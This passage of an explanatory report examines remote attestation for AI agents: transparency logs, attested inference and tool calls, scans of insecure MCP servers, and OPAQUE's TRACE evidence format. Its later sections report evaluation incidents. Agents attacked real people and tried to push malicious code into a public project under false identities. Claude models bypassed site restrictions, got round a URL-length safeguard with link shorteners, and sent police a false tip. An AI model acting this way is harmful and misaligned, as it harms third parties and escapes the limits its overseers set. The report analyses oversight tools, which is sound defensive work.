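To prove that r₁ is in the log, the provider supplies r₂ and H(r₃ ‖ r₄), and the customer recalculates the root. The proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million releases. Removing or changing an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the tampering.

A provider that runs its own log could still show one customer a different root from everyone else's, so people have to compare the roots they receive. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the consistency of the company's log.

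The log also doesn't show what a release does. If the provider's builds are reproducible, as Cohere's are, the malicious version would either match no public source or match source in which the copying is visible. But this helps only if somebody rebuilds the code and compares the hashes.

Apple publishes the compiled software for every production release but only some of the source code. Researchers can run, modify and debug a release in a simulated server on a Mac. This allows real scrutiny, but a well-hidden backdoor is harder to find in compiled software than in source code.

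Detection may also come late. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, or less if an update replaces it. Phones could send data to a release for weeks before outsiders can inspect it. Akama and colleagues accept a shorter delay of about a day when using public logs of web certificates to monitor attested websites.

### Attested inference and attested tool calls

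PCC and Model Vault Encrypted provide attested *inference*, which protects the prompt and the model's answer. If the invoice agent used Cohere's model, the invoice would reach the model through an attested channel, and the model's request to pay $4,800 would come back through it. The agent's orchestration code would then send that request to the payments company over ordinary TLS, unless the agent operator and the payments company had arranged their own attestation. In that case, the payments company would have no evidence of the agent's policy, and the operator would have no evidence of the payment program.

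Attested inference is easier to deploy than attested tool calls because one company can supply both ends of the connection. Apple makes the phone and the server, and Cohere supplies the proxy and the model service. Tool calls usually connect software from different companies, and those companies must agree on evidence formats, reference values and a verifier.

Public evidence of attested tool calls in production is thin. The clearest candidate is Confidential MCP, a product from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. In a June announcement, OPAQUE (2026) said the platform that includes Confidential MCP was in "active engagements" with financial institutions, software companies and national AI projects. OPAQUE named no customers, and an engagement could be a trial.

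OPAQUE (2026) reported in August that a software library for its related record format, TRACE, had been downloaded more than 135,000 times in ten weeks. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated build systems can download the same package every time they run. OPAQUE didn't report how many agents were deployed or how many calls were attested. Other companies may use attested tool calls without publicising them, but the available figures don't show that such calls are in regular use.

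### What scans of MCP servers found

Many tool servers on the public internet don't even ask who is calling. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, researchers searched two databases of internet-connected machines, found 28,715 possible servers, and confirmed 7,973 by sending each an MCP greeting:

| How the server checks its clients | Servers | Share |
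|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.0% |

Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40.6% overstates the immediate danger. But one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

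The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Almost all the servers had problems with *dynamic client registration*, which lets a new client program register itself without anyone approving it. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account.

The 119 servers aren't a random sample, because the researchers could test only servers that supported automatic registration and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. Better-protected servers were therefore less likely to be tested, so the share of all servers with flaws is probably below 100%.

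A second study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), actively probed servers for a wider range of weaknesses. It combined eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. The tests found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including some that let an attacker run database commands. Across the 640 confirmed servers, 687 tools could run operating-system commands without access controls.

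Padilla found no OAuth on 91.8% of the tested servers, but these may not all have been open, because the figure includes servers that require an API key instead. The comparable figure from the larger study is about 70%. Neither figure describes the whole population well. The search company Censys had counted over 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026, and Padilla tested about 2% of that number.

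Of the 464 servers that Padilla found in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers releasing servers quickly and without security review. But it's hard to tell from a scan whether a server has been abandoned, has moved to a new address or is temporarily down.

In *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the source code of 9,403 servers instead of testing live services. Of these servers, 720 contained cryptographic code, and 19.7% of those 720 misused it, for example by writing secret keys into the program or using obsolete ciphers. Attested channels need correct nonces, signatures and bindings, so developers of tool servers should use a well-tested library for these instead of writing their own.

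Neither authentication nor attestation provides the other. The studies mainly measured whether a server checks its clients, while attestation of a tool server lets clients check the server. The exposed customer database could have run in a confidential VM and produced valid evidence that correctly identified its program, and the program would still have given its records to anyone who asked.

An attested tool server also needs suitable hardware, published reference values, a client that checks them, and someone to approve every update. That is a lot of work for developers who haven't set up a password, and it makes little sense for a server that will run for only a few days. Attestation is more realistic for the few tools that handle payments or confidential records, where the provider has security staff and a regular release process.

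### TRACE, Agent Manifest and Confidential MCP

OPAQUE has three projects meant to bring attestation to agents. **Agent Manifest**, released as open source in June 2026, describes an agent before it acts: what it is, which resources it may use, who approved it and which policies apply. **Confidential MCP** runs in protected hardware between an agent and its tools, applies a policy to each call and produces evidence of the result. **TRACE** (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a common format for that evidence.

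The Linux Foundation took over the governance of TRACE in August 2026. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates worked on TRACE with OPAQUE. In its announcement, OPAQUE also credited the Coalition for Secure AI with a role in the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that OPAQUE's and the Linux Foundation's statements no longer mentioned the coalition.

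TRACE mostly combines existing standards, including the roles from RFC 9334. Version 0.1 is a preview that may still change. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the format's page in the public index of Python packages, includes an example record for a payments agent on AMD hardware. The example doesn't label which fields the hardware supports, so the last column below is an inference from how SEV-SNP evidence works:

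| Field | Content | Who or what stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Type of hardware and a measurement | The processor |
| Key | Public key for checking the record | The processor, if its evidence includes the key's hash |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, version, and whether the runtime enforces them | The measured software |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the transcript and number of calls (three) | The measured software |
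| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | The measured software if it loads the weights, otherwise the model provider |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Whoever labelled the data |
| Build provenance | Build service and hash of the build | The build service |
| Appraisal | Result of the attestation check | The verifier |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in a public log | The log |

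Only the runtime measurement comes directly from the processor. The policy and transcript fields are only as reliable as the measured software, whose code OPAQUE has published for outsiders to review.

The example's model field names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights, but hardware attestation on the customer's side can't verify either. Anthropic doesn't give customers those weights, so their software could only copy a hash that Anthropic supplied. It couldn't detect whether a different model had answered.

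The enforcement setting also matters. The example sets it to "enforce", which implies that other settings exist. A relying party that checked only the policy's hash might accept a system that recorded violations without blocking them.

### What an agent "actually did"

OPAQUE claimed in its June announcement that its product lets a company prove what its AI "actually did", and lets a customer check this without trusting OPAQUE or the company running the AI. This claim is only partly justified.

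A TRACE record for the invoice agent could show that three tool calls passed through approved software and that the policy allowed them. If the payments company had the transcript, it could recalculate the hash to check the transcript, then read the account number and the amount. This would be much better evidence than an ordinary log, which the agent operator could edit after a dispute. Without the transcript, the company would learn little more than the number of calls, so somebody has to store the transcript securely and be willing to share it.

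The record covers only calls that go through Confidential MCP, so it would miss a payment the agent made through a bank's website. The public log contains only records that somebody submitted, so the absence of a record doesn't show that nothing happened.

The transcript could also contain a false receipt from a dishonest payment server, and the hash would prove only that the agent received it. The example record has no field for who owns or holds the machine, so a relying party couldn't use the record to rule out a forgery made with an extracted attestation key.

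OPAQUE could fairly make the narrower claim that TRACE can prove which calls passed through a reviewed program and what that program decided, as long as the hardware's keys are safe. Checking this without trusting OPAQUE requires someone else to review the program.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In its August announcement, OPAQUE argued that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. Two other incidents help test how useful such proof would be. Neither organisation involved reported using remote attestation, so everything below about what attestation would have shown is inference.

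In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

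AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure what the models could do, so the agents hadn't escaped. Attestation evidence from the test machines would have matched the configuration that AISI had approved. AISI could have used that evidence to confirm that nobody had tampered with the test, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents did.

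In later replays, AISI edited Mythos 5's summary of events to make clear that the model's target was a real person unrelated to the test. This did not reduce the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

Attestation could still have usefully identified the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions. A relying party with these results would have good reason to care which model was asking for access.

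But such results apply only to the situation and model version tested. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Proof that an agent was running the newest model from a familiar company would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring. The agents needed the internet to download tools, so a policy gate would have had to allow downloads while blocking new accounts, messages and code submissions. A list of permitted websites would not have been enough, because GitHub hosted both useful tools and the project that the agent attacked. If a gate had distinguished reading from writing, an outside reviewer could have used attestation to confirm that the gate was running throughout the test.

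### Claude's actions on public websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that these included exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on data. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. In most cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

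An earlier set of incidents makes a useful contrast. Anthropic reported four cases in which it told Claude that a cybersecurity test had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Together, the two disclosures include several kinds of failure:

| Intended restriction | What happened | What attestation could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | The connection was open | The wrong network settings, if the evidence covered them |
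| Stop before the final submission of a form | Claude submitted the form several times | The instruction was in the prompt |
| Limit on the length of web addresses | Several models used link shorteners | The limit was running |
| None on submitting forms | Claude sent police a false tip about a homicide | No such rule existed |

In the case of the open connection, a verifier that required proof that the machine had no internet access could have rejected the faulty configuration before the test began. It would have missed a fault outside the measured system, such as a mistake in an outside router. It would also have accepted the faulty configuration if somebody had calculated the reference value from those settings.

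The prompt restricted submitting the form, but Claude submitted it anyway, apparently by mistake, because it had expected another confirmation page. Attesting the prompt could not have prevented this, but a gate that blocked submissions could have.

The length limit, meant to block injection attacks among other things, worked as its developers wrote it, but short links fit within it and defeated its purpose. Attestation would have confirmed that the approved limit was running, which might have delayed the discovery that it was the wrong limit. A better safeguard would follow each short link and check the full address before letting the agent open it.

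Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. A signed record of the submission could have helped the police trace the tip, but someone would have had to notice that record among a huge number of others. In Anthropic's review of the cybersecurity tests, the first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second scan. Signatures could have shown that nobody had altered those transcripts, but Anthropic would still have had to search them.
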